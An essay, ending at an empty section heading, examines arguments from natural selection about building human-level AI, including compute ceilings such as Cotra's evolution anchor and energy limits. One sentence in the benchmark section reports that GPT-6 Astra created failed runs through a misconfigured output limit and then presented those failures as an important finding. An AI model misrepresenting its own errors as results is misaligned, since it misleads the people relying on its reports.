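# Evolution as an argument about building superhuman AI: what natural selection, and the limits of one planet, do and do not show

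## How evolution made human intelligence and how AI systems are trained

Natural selection, a process with no designer or plan, produced the human mind. People have drawn conclusions about artificial intelligence (AI) from that fact since at least 1976, when the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people mastered it, and Moravec thought that brains show the same about intelligence, as Shulman and Bostrom recount in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Other writers have used evolutionary history to estimate the resources needed to build AI or to predict how it will develop. Still others think we can learn little about machines from the history of animals.

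Most of these arguments concern human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people in nearly all kinds of mental work. Some extend to superhuman AI, which would clearly exceed the best people in nearly all of it. Both kinds of argument compare the evolution of brains with the training of AI systems.

### Natural selection

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea of natural selection in 1858. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes one of Darwin's examples. Wolves differ in leg length. Longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, and the pups inherit the long legs. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population.

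The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and some variants leave more offspring than others. A population that meets all three will usually change, but Peter Godfrey-Smith describes an exception in "Evolution and Natural Selection", a chapter of his *Philosophy of Biology*. Suppose tall parents have more children than short ones, but their children tend to be shorter than they are. The two effects can cancel and leave the population unchanged.

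Biologists use "fitness" to mean the expected reproductive success of a variant in its environment. "Expected" is meant in the statistical sense, so an animal with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has an expected number of five, however many it actually leaves. Some variants spread or vanish by chance, which biologists call drift.

A modest reproductive advantage adds up quickly, as a simple model shows. In a large population of microbes that copy themselves exactly, a share *p* carries a variant and leaves an average of *a* offspring each, while the rest leave *b*. In the next generation the variant's share is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). If the variant starts at 1 per cent and leaves 10 per cent more offspring than the rest, its share rises to only about 1.1 per cent after one generation but exceeds 99 per cent after 97 generations.

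Natural selection depends on a trait's current effects on survival and reproduction. A mutation that would help only in combination with another has no advantage until the other appears. Greater intelligence is likewise favoured only when it is useful at the time, because a larger brain burns more energy and takes longer to mature, and the benefits in survival and offspring must outweigh those drawbacks.

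Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection helps create new variants, whereas the botanist Hugo de Vries called it "only a sieve" that sorts variants produced by something else. The evolution of the eye suggests how selection could do this. A light-sensitive patch of skin is useful by itself, so selection makes it common. There are then many more animals in which a further mutation can turn a patch into a slightly better one. Repeated often enough, this process yields organs that no single mutation could have produced.

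### From the first nervous systems to people

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, but nervous tissue first arose only about 550 to 600 million years ago, in worm-like animals. The human and chimpanzee lines split about 7.4 million years ago, by the date used in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 300,000 generations.

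Most of the growth in human brain size happened in the last three million years. *Sahelanthropus*, known from fossils found in Chad, may be the oldest known member of the human line and lived around 7 million years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts its brain at 360 to 370 millilitres, a little below the modern chimpanzee average of 405. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, brain volume grew over the last three million years from about 450 millilitres in *Australopithecus* to between 1,350 and 1,500 in Neanderthals and modern humans.

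Even then the growth was uneven. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped fossil skulls into intervals of 100,000 years and found that brain size increased in two phases, one from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and one from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed relatively little for a long period before each phase. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* dates the emergence of *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago, during the later phase.

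Brain size only partly explains what a modern adult can do, because those abilities depend on three layers of information that change at very different speeds.

The slowest layer is the genome, which natural selection shapes over generations. It can encode surprisingly complete skills. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives the example of the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth, before it has had time to learn how. But the human genome is too small to specify every synapse, or junction between nerve cells, in the brain. Patel puts its size at three gigabytes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, his October 2025 interview with Karpathy, and a human brain has on the order of a hundred trillion synapses. The genome therefore has to carry something more like a recipe for growing a brain that can learn.

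Much of the rest comes from within-lifetime learning, which is everything an animal's brain learns between birth and death. Humans have an unusually long time for it. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* reports that a newborn human's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,350 in an adult, and that it has a growth spurt in the first two years that chimpanzees lack. What an animal learns does not enter its genome, so it is lost when the animal dies unless another animal has picked it up.

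Through culture, each generation starts with some of what earlier ones learned. People pass on techniques, stories and institutions through imitation, speech and, for the last few thousand years, writing. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of a book on intelligence, Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that culture evolves much faster than genes do, and that most human achievement is collective. He cites an experiment in which most people, including some cyclists, could not correctly draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go. Societies can still build bicycles because the knowledge is spread across their members and records, so no one person needs to know all of it.

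### How developers train an AI system

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes a neural network as a collection of simple connected units, often thousands to billions of them, with adjustable numbers throughout. Engineers call these numbers parameters or weights. An input, such as a sentence or an image, enters the network as a string of numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers using its weights, layer by layer, to produce an output. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. The training process, rather than a programmer, has to find the final weights.

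It does so mainly by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the network's error. For example, a network with a single weight, *w*, might multiply its input by *w*, and the right answer for the input 2 might be 6. When *w* is 1, the network gives 2, which is 4 too low. The error is usually measured as the square of this difference, which is 16. The slope of the error at this point, found by calculus, is −16, so the error falls as *w* rises. The method therefore raises *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8, the network's answer becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. The next step raises *w* to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.07. After ten steps, *w* is about 2.99, close to the correct value of 3.

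A large network is trained the same way, but it has billions of weights, each with its own slope. A procedure called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, and then all the weights change slightly at the same time. How closely this resembles what natural selection does to genomes is a separate technical question.

The result of gradient descent depends on how error is defined. For a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, the first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network predict each token from those before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the correct one a low probability, the error is large, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Patel cites Meta's Llama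 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and has 70 billion weights in one version.

Karpathy thinks that during pretraining a network takes in a great deal of knowledge and also develops general procedures for spotting and continuing patterns, because these help it predict text that is full of patterns. The procedures let a trained model pick up a new task from a few examples in the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. Erden notes that the model's weights do not change, so the adaptation is temporary.

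The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher score more likely. Developers might give the model a mathematics problem with a known answer and have it write sixteen solutions. A program checks the answers, and the training adjusts the weights so that the steps in the successful attempts become more probable and those in the failures less so. This does not require correct solutions written by people. Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), describes reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check as the major new stage of 2025. Models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between strategies, although nobody had specified those strategies for them.

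Pretraining and reinforcement learning use different scores, but each tends to keep whatever improves its score, including habits the developers never had in mind. "Training pressure" is a convenient name for this tendency.

All this takes arithmetic, which researchers measure in FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A number of FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second is a speed. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the writer Scott Alexander puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP. The Japanese K computer, the most powerful in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote their paper, ran at 10^16 FLOP per second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months.

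By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP per weight for each token of training text. For the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, this comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Numbers this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times 10^23 FLOP, or two orders of magnitude more.

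### Four conclusions about AI

The most modest conclusion people draw from evolution is that human-level AI is possible. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers go further and expect engineers to build it fairly soon. Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can probably do it too, and before long.

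A bolder claim puts an upper limit on the computation engineers would need. If the computation done by all animal nervous systems over their whole history was enough to find a human mind, a search of that size should be enough for engineers too. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra included an estimate of this kind, called the evolution anchor, as one of several in her 2020 report on when advanced AI would arrive. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had argued in 2008 that engineers could repeat evolution's progress with far less computation than evolution used.

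Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use human evolution as an analogy for how AI will develop. Soares said in a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking that their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this analogy. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, who opposes this way of arguing, summarises the argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. In his summary, evolution slowly built brains that learn much faster than evolution does, and human abilities then grew enormously in a very short time. Proponents expect the slow process of AI training to produce a fast learner too, with an equally sudden rise in ability.

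In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) calls the rise of human abilities a bad analogy for AI training. Karpathy is also wary of comparisons with animals. He says developers train models by having them imitate what people have put on the internet, not by running anything like evolution.

Someone can accept some of these positions and reject others. Anyone who believes that evolution sets an upper limit on the computation needed to build AI must also believe that AI is possible, but someone can believe AI is possible without accepting that limit. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, accepts that AI is possible but rejects estimates of how much computation it will take. He thinks AI with general abilities will predictably come, because human brains show that the problem has a solution, but he considers the amount of computation that evolution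 used nearly useless for working out when. He also expects AI to repeat the sudden rise in human abilities. Pope rejects that expectation because of how training works, but someone could accept all his reasons and still agree with Moravec that brains prove AI possible. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody knows how to run.

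## The view that evolution proves human-level AI can be built

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) suggested that intelligence might be easier to construct than people assumed, because evolution had arrived at it more than once. Octopuses and people both descend from a very simple creature with a primitive net of nerves, so octopuses evolved their large brains and sharp eyes independently. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster sealed in a fishbowl and, after probing the bowl and retreating to its den several times, pulls out the cork. Birds last shared an ancestor with people about 300 million years ago. Most birds outdo all mammals except the higher primates at some kinds of learning, and they do it with parts of the brain that mammals lack.

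Moravec's comparison with flight was also about engine power. A machine with too little power for its weight can hardly fly, as in his example of Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft, but "with enough power anything will fly". He thought AI researchers were stuck because their computers also lacked power. He estimated that the computers of 1976 fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of a million, and that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

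John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He shared Moravec's optimism about AI but thought the field lacked ideas more than computing power. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, and he thought existing computers might already be powerful enough if someone knew how to program them. He also warned against copying animals too closely, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

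The history of flight supports Moravec's view that AI is possible, but it is little help in predicting when AI will be built. Leonardo da Vinci studied birds and drew flying machines in the late fifteenth century, yet the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903. Birds were equally good evidence in both periods that flight was possible, but the Wrights also had a light petrol engine and a better understanding of wings and control.

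### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made the argument without estimating computing power. He thought the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms. His second premise was that people can do what evolution did, and he supported it by pointing out that evolution has no foresight. If such an unintelligent process can produce a mind, people, who can plan, should in principle do it much faster.

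Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it would probably arrive before 2100. He also attached the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI.

Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had supernatural help, relied on something non-mechanical, needed an enormous amount of luck, or followed a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, and he treats extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle. This makes the second premise easier to accept, since it now concerns only an ordinary mechanical process. But it makes the first premise, that evolution produced human intelligence,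 easier to doubt. That premise had looked like plain biology, and now it also claims that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

He leaves open how people will build AI. They might copy a brain neuron by neuron, evolve programs, use machine learning or write the program directly, and he doubts only the last. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) had complained that an earlier talk, in which he discussed evolving AI in a virtual environment, had not clearly distinguished natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. The complaint is partly fair, because matching evolution's result is a different project from rerunning evolution on a computer, and each needs its own evidence.

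### Shulman and Bostrom's two arguments

Shulman and Bostrom treat these as two separate arguments. They call the more general one the argument from problem difficulty. In slightly simplified form:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
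4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will build human-level AI before long.

In this argument, building AI means searching through possible programs for one that would be intelligent on a computer people could make. Evolution's success suggests that such programs are not too rare or isolated to find. Whether a search can reach them depends largely on whether small improvements lead all the way there, because a search that keeps whatever works slightly better can get stuck where no small change helps.

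Their other argument, from evolutionary algorithms, shares the first two premises. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that tests a population of candidate designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this many times. The argument adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to do as much selection on a human timescale as nature did over our whole evolutionary past. Engineers could then evolve a human-level intelligence without first understanding how it works.

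Shulman and Bostrom tested that premise by estimating the amount of computation involved. They found that simulating all the neurons would take far more computing power than another century of hardware progress would supply. Engineers could certainly avoid some of the work, because they would not have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell and could select directly for intelligence, whereas much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much this would save, and they doubted that it would be enough, which left the argument from problem difficulty.

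### From evolution to engineers

The first premise of that argument is well established. The second is less secure, because any beings who wonder about their origins will find that they evolved, however rarely evolution produces such beings. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this problem does not defeat the argument, though how much the problem weakens it depends on unsettled questions about probability.

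Intelligence could be very hard to engineer even if evolution can reliably produce it given a planet and a few billion years. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Each was a trial in a physically realistic world that no one had to build. Engineers get far fewer trials, but they can plan, reuse what worked and start again when a design reaches a dead end.

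The history of animals cannot show whether engineers' planning makes up for having fewer trials. Shulman and Bostrom therefore insist that optimism about AI researchers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. That support was mixed in 2010, when Chalmers acknowledged that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that hopeful predictions had repeatedly ended in disappointment.

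Too much faith in engineers causes a different problem. If they can solve even problems that would be extremely difficult for blind evolution, it hardly matters whether intelligence was easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom say the evolutionary argument would then be "otiose", meaning it would serve no purpose. People built radios and Moon rockets without evidence from evolution that either was possible.

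A calculation with invented numbers shows when evolution's example matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that intelligence is hard to evolve. They give engineers an 80 per cent chance of building human-level AI this century if intelligence is not hard to evolve, and a 20 per cent chance if it is. Their overall estimate is therefore 50 per cent, and it would rise to 80 per cent if they learned that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

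An optimist about engineers might put those two chances at 95 and 90 per cent. The same discovery would then raise the optimist's overall estimate only from 92.5 to 95 per cent. For a pessimist who puts them at 5 and 1 per cent, the estimate would rise from 3 to 5 per cent. The increase equals the probability that intelligence is hard for evolution, multiplied by the difference between the two chances. Evolution's example therefore matters most to people who think engineers can solve the problems that are manageable for evolution, but few of the others.

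Shulman and Bostrom accept the remaining premise, that engineers will probably build AI before long if it is not extremely difficult. Chalmers's defeaters are the main exception, since people can choose not to build something they could build.

### Possible in principle and possible soon

Writers use the evolutionary argument to support the weak conclusion that people could in principle build human-level AI and the strong conclusion that they will build it soon.

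Masley (2026) defends the idea behind the weak conclusion in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*. He argues that if evolution was unguided, a blind process built every part of human thought out of physical parts, one small step at a time. He thinks no non-physical ingredient got in along the way, because natural selection could have used one only if it affected bodies enough to influence which animals reproduced. Physicists should then have been able to detect it, and they never have. Masley thinks many people who accept unguided evolution have not absorbed this, because they still talk as if physical processes could never amount to "real" understanding or creativity.

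Someone can accept the weak conclusion without agreeing with Masley about everything. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he thinks the evidence suggests that the brain works mechanically. For this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can set aside the philosopher John Searle's objection that a machine could behave like a person and still have no mind.

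The physicist Roger Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, an ordinary computer could never match the brain, even if the brain is entirely physical and evolved in small steps. Chalmers replies that engineers could build a machine that uses the same quantum processes. His reply defends the claim that people could build some kind of intelligent machine, but it leaves open whether that machine could be a digital computer of the kind AI companies use today.

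Living brains show that physical matter can produce intelligent behaviour. Evolutionary history also shows that a process without foresight can produce such brains, starting from animals without brains. This matters because a physically possible design can still be too hard for anyone to find.

The strong conclusion requires a timetable, which evolution does not provide. Chalmers lists several earlier forecasts. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted a machine far more intelligent than any person by 2000. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers notes that some forecasts extrapolate from hardware trends, while others, including Kurzweil's, depend on when people will be able to emulate a whole brain.

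Moravec also based his dates on hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. In a book chapter from the same year, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimated that computer capacity was growing about ten million times faster than nervous systems' capacity had during our evolution. He used evolution to gauge the computer industry's pace, and his forecast depended on how long the industry could keep up that pace.

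### What AI systems have added to the evidence

When Moravec and Chalmers wrote, brains were the only working examples of general intelligence. AI systems now provide evidence too, and some of the strongest is in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index and also scores some subjects separately. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

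OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, has since set a record of 174 on Epoch's overall index.

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested whether six models could do its own staff's work. It gave them 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each score is the share of an employee's requirements that the model's work met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 per cent means Epoch would be willing to hand the task over to the model.

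The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong and her colleagues warn that this does not put AI 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that someone could carry out. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined work. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

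In November, Hong reported results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

The gap is similar on paid freelance projects, though it is shrinking. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which human evaluators compare an AI system's work with a professional's on projects including architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. When the test was first released, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8 per cent.

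These systems are not yet human-level AI. They are far better than most people at mathematics but worse than a competent employee at many open-ended tasks. Shulman and Bostrom expected this kind of unevenness because software was already superhuman in many fields. They thought AI was unlikely to reach the human level in every field at once, except perhaps by closely copying a brain.

The evolutionary argument is now almost redundant for mathematics, because a program that already does difficult mathematics is better evidence of what machines can do than any brain is. The argument is still useful for tasks where machines fall short, such as planning a research project and judging which of its results matter. Human researchers do both, and their brains are physical products of evolution, so the weak conclusion still counts against the view that no machine ever could.

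Tests repeated over months are much better evidence about timing than evolutionary history, though they are also imperfect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

The success of AI is much weaker evidence that intelligence was easy for evolution to find. Developers did not have to start where evolution did, because they could train their models on an enormous amount of human writing. Even if human intelligence took extraordinary luck to evolve, that writing would still exist, and engineers could use it without needing the same luck.

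## The view that evolution's computation caps the cost of building AI

Some writers use evolution to estimate the most computation that building AI could require. If engineers can search for an intelligent design at least as efficiently as natural selection did, they should need no more computation than it used, and a more efficient search might need far less.

The argument requires that the estimate include all the computation that mattered and that the engineers' search be at least as good as evolution's. It also assumes that evolution did not succeed through rare luck, since the computation used in a lucky search is a poor guide to how much a second attempt would need.

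### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom started with insects because there are so many of them. They took a figure of 10^19 living insects and assumed each had 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does. This was deliberately generous, as most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied the total of 10^24 neurons by ten to allow for all other animals. Before farming began, all living humans together had fewer than 10^18 neurons.

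The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes about 1.2 million, and models that divide the cell into many compartments take a thousand to ten thousand times as much as that. A model that treats groups of neurons as units could take a hundred to a thousand times less computation than the simple one.

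Shulman and Bostrom then imagined compressing a billion years of evolution into one year, so the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life. They put the required speed at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs: 10^25 neurons, times 10^10 FLOP per second per neuron for the most detailed models, times 10^9 for the speedup. The lower figure is a thousand times smaller than their inputs imply, because their least demanding models take about 1 FLOP per second per neuron, which gives 10^34.

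A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a computer running for a year at these speeds would perform between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, using the corrected minimum. The range spans ten orders of magnitude only because we don't know how much of a neuron's behaviour a simulation has to capture. Shulman and Bostrom did not know whether avoiding evolution's waste would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

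### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra's 2020 report, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation in full. She multiplied three numbers:

- about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons appeared
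- about 10^21 animals alive at any moment
- about 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal's nervous system

The product is 10^41 FLOP. Cotra treated the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, and she estimated that together they perform about 10^25 FLOP per second. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform nearly as much. But the human population was far smaller for almost all of our history, so Cotra based her estimate on nematodes alone.

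Cotra's total may be too low even as a count of neural computation. At 1,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would perform 10^28 FLOP per second, a thousand times her figure. Insects have only a tenth of those neurons but would still perform a hundred times as much computation as the nematodes in Cotra's estimate. In his February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees with Cotra that the contribution of every animal except nematodes is negligible. That is hard to reconcile with the insect count, though the count is generous.

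Alexander also mistakenly gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP. Cotra's own multiplication gives 10^41, and so does Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary on which Cotra gave detailed feedback.

The evolution anchor was the highest of six estimates that Cotra combined. Three of the others were based on the computation needed to train a neural network with the processing power of the human brain. They differed in the "horizon", which is roughly how much experience the network needs before researchers can tell whether a change to it has helped. Of the remaining two, one was based on the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up, and the other on the size of the human genome.

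| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent of the probability to the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount of computation. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, and spending on a single training run to reach at most 1 per cent of the largest country's economic output. Her combined forecast put the probability of transformative AI at about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by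 2100.

The evolution anchor had little influence on those dates. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast based only on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates. The evolution anchor mattered more to people who doubted the other five. Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he summarised the report, calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" in *Forecasting transformative AI*. The analysis still gave about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100.

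### A ceiling from sunlight

The number of worms alive 400 million years ago is a guess, but physicists know fairly well how much energy the Earth receives. Ege Erdil used this to set a separate limit on evolution's computation in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Ordinary computing erases information, and erasing a bit, the smallest unit of information, always releases some heat. The least energy this can take is the Landauer limit, *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, close to the temperature of the Earth's surface, the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

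The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. If all of it went into perfectly efficient computing, the Landauer limit would allow about 10^45 bit erasures a year. Erdil started from 10^47 because he used a temperature of 3 kelvin, and he corrected for the Earth's warmth afterwards. Ahuja and Schmidt describe his other reductions in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures. Real physical systems use perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the limit. Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the Earth's energy went into evolution.

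Together these reductions leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36, which over a billion years comes to 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure. His method avoids having to count animals, but all three reductions are rough guesses.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower this ceiling. They reasoned that a human brain turns energy into computation far more efficiently than the average patch of sunlit ground or sea, so if all the energy the Earth received had gone into computing at the brain's efficiency, the total should exceed the computation evolution performed. They reported a ceiling of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, or 2 × 10^40 using the energy needs of the whole body. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10^41.

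Those figures do not follow from the method. An energy supply of 4 × 10^24 joules a year is about 1.3 × 10^17 watts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so that supply could power roughly 6 × 10^15 brains. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, they would perform 6 × 10^30 FLOP per second, or about 2 × 10^47 FLOP over a billion years. That is more than a million times the published figure. Ahuja and Schmidt released the work as a draft, and they may have left out a conversion between years and seconds.

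The corrected number is a looser ceiling than Erdil's because it is calculated as if all sunlight fed brains. Dividing it by 100 to 1,000, Erdil's allowance for energy that evolution did not use, gives between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45. This is close to his own result, but it relies on an estimate for a real brain instead of his two guesses about efficiency. On present evidence, a cautious ceiling on evolution's neural computation is therefore closer to 10^45 than to 10^41.

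### The cost of a world to evolve in

All these figures cover only what nervous systems did and leave out the world they responded to, which Sempere thinks is a serious omission. Anyone rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the surroundings that made each animal's neurons fire, just as a program learning to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network.

Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. His low-end example was the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Running one copy for a billion years would take less than 10^29 FLOP, which is less than a trillionth of 10^41. Simulating everything would take far more. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, allows one FLOP per second for every atom in 10 billion people, then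 multiplies by a million for other life and the environment, for a total of 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think even this is too low for a molecular simulation, because the atoms interact.

The ceiling depends heavily on whether the simulated animals can share an environment. If engineers used as much computation for a shared environment as Cotra's estimate allows for neurons, the total would only double. The environment would then get 10^25 FLOP per second, enough to give every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface (5 × 10^14 square metres in all) its own computer capable of running Minecraft. But if each of the 10^21 worms needed a separate computer of that kind, the environment would take 50 million times as much computation as the neurons, and the ceiling would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

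Shulman and Bostrom had already given the best reply, which is that the most efficient environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to closely resemble nature. Engineers could design an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and test a creature's abilities without simulating its whole life. Language model training supports this, since the models' environment is mostly text and takes almost no computation to run.

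The reply makes AI seem to need less computation, but it also changes the argument. Evolution shows only that a rich physical world can produce intelligence, so anyone who relies on a simple artificial one needs evidence from AI research instead. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that might be enough. They concluded that any answer would rest on speculation about what evolution could have worked with, rather than on the environment in which it actually happened.

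Sempere suggested that people who relied on Cotra's forecast should shift their views by only 0.1 to 10 per cent, or by more if the evolution anchor was what had convinced them.

### Whether engineers search as well as evolution did

Jennifer Lin also questions the other condition. In a review that Ahuja and Schmidt describe, she argues that evolution could search a much wider range of designs than the AI methods of 2020 could. Brains have more complicated wiring than artificial networks, signals run through them in both directions, and their structure changes during an animal's life. If human-level intelligence depends on features like these, a search confined to standard neural networks could miss it however long it ran. Lin did not estimate how much this would add to the cost.

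Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the anchor errs in the opposite direction. Evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient compared with modern training methods that he would cut the anchor's weight from 10 per cent to 3. Karnofsky likewise expects machine learning to progress much faster than natural selection did by trial and error. He adds that engineers could, in principle, rediscover whatever is special about human brains by rerunning the whole history of selection.

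Both sides could be right, because modern training may be far more efficient than evolution at improving a given kind of network and still be unable to reach some designs that evolution found. The amount of computation evolution used is most reliable as an upper limit for a developer who would use that much computation and, if necessary, copy evolution's method, which no AI company plans to do.

### What a very high ceiling can reveal about dates

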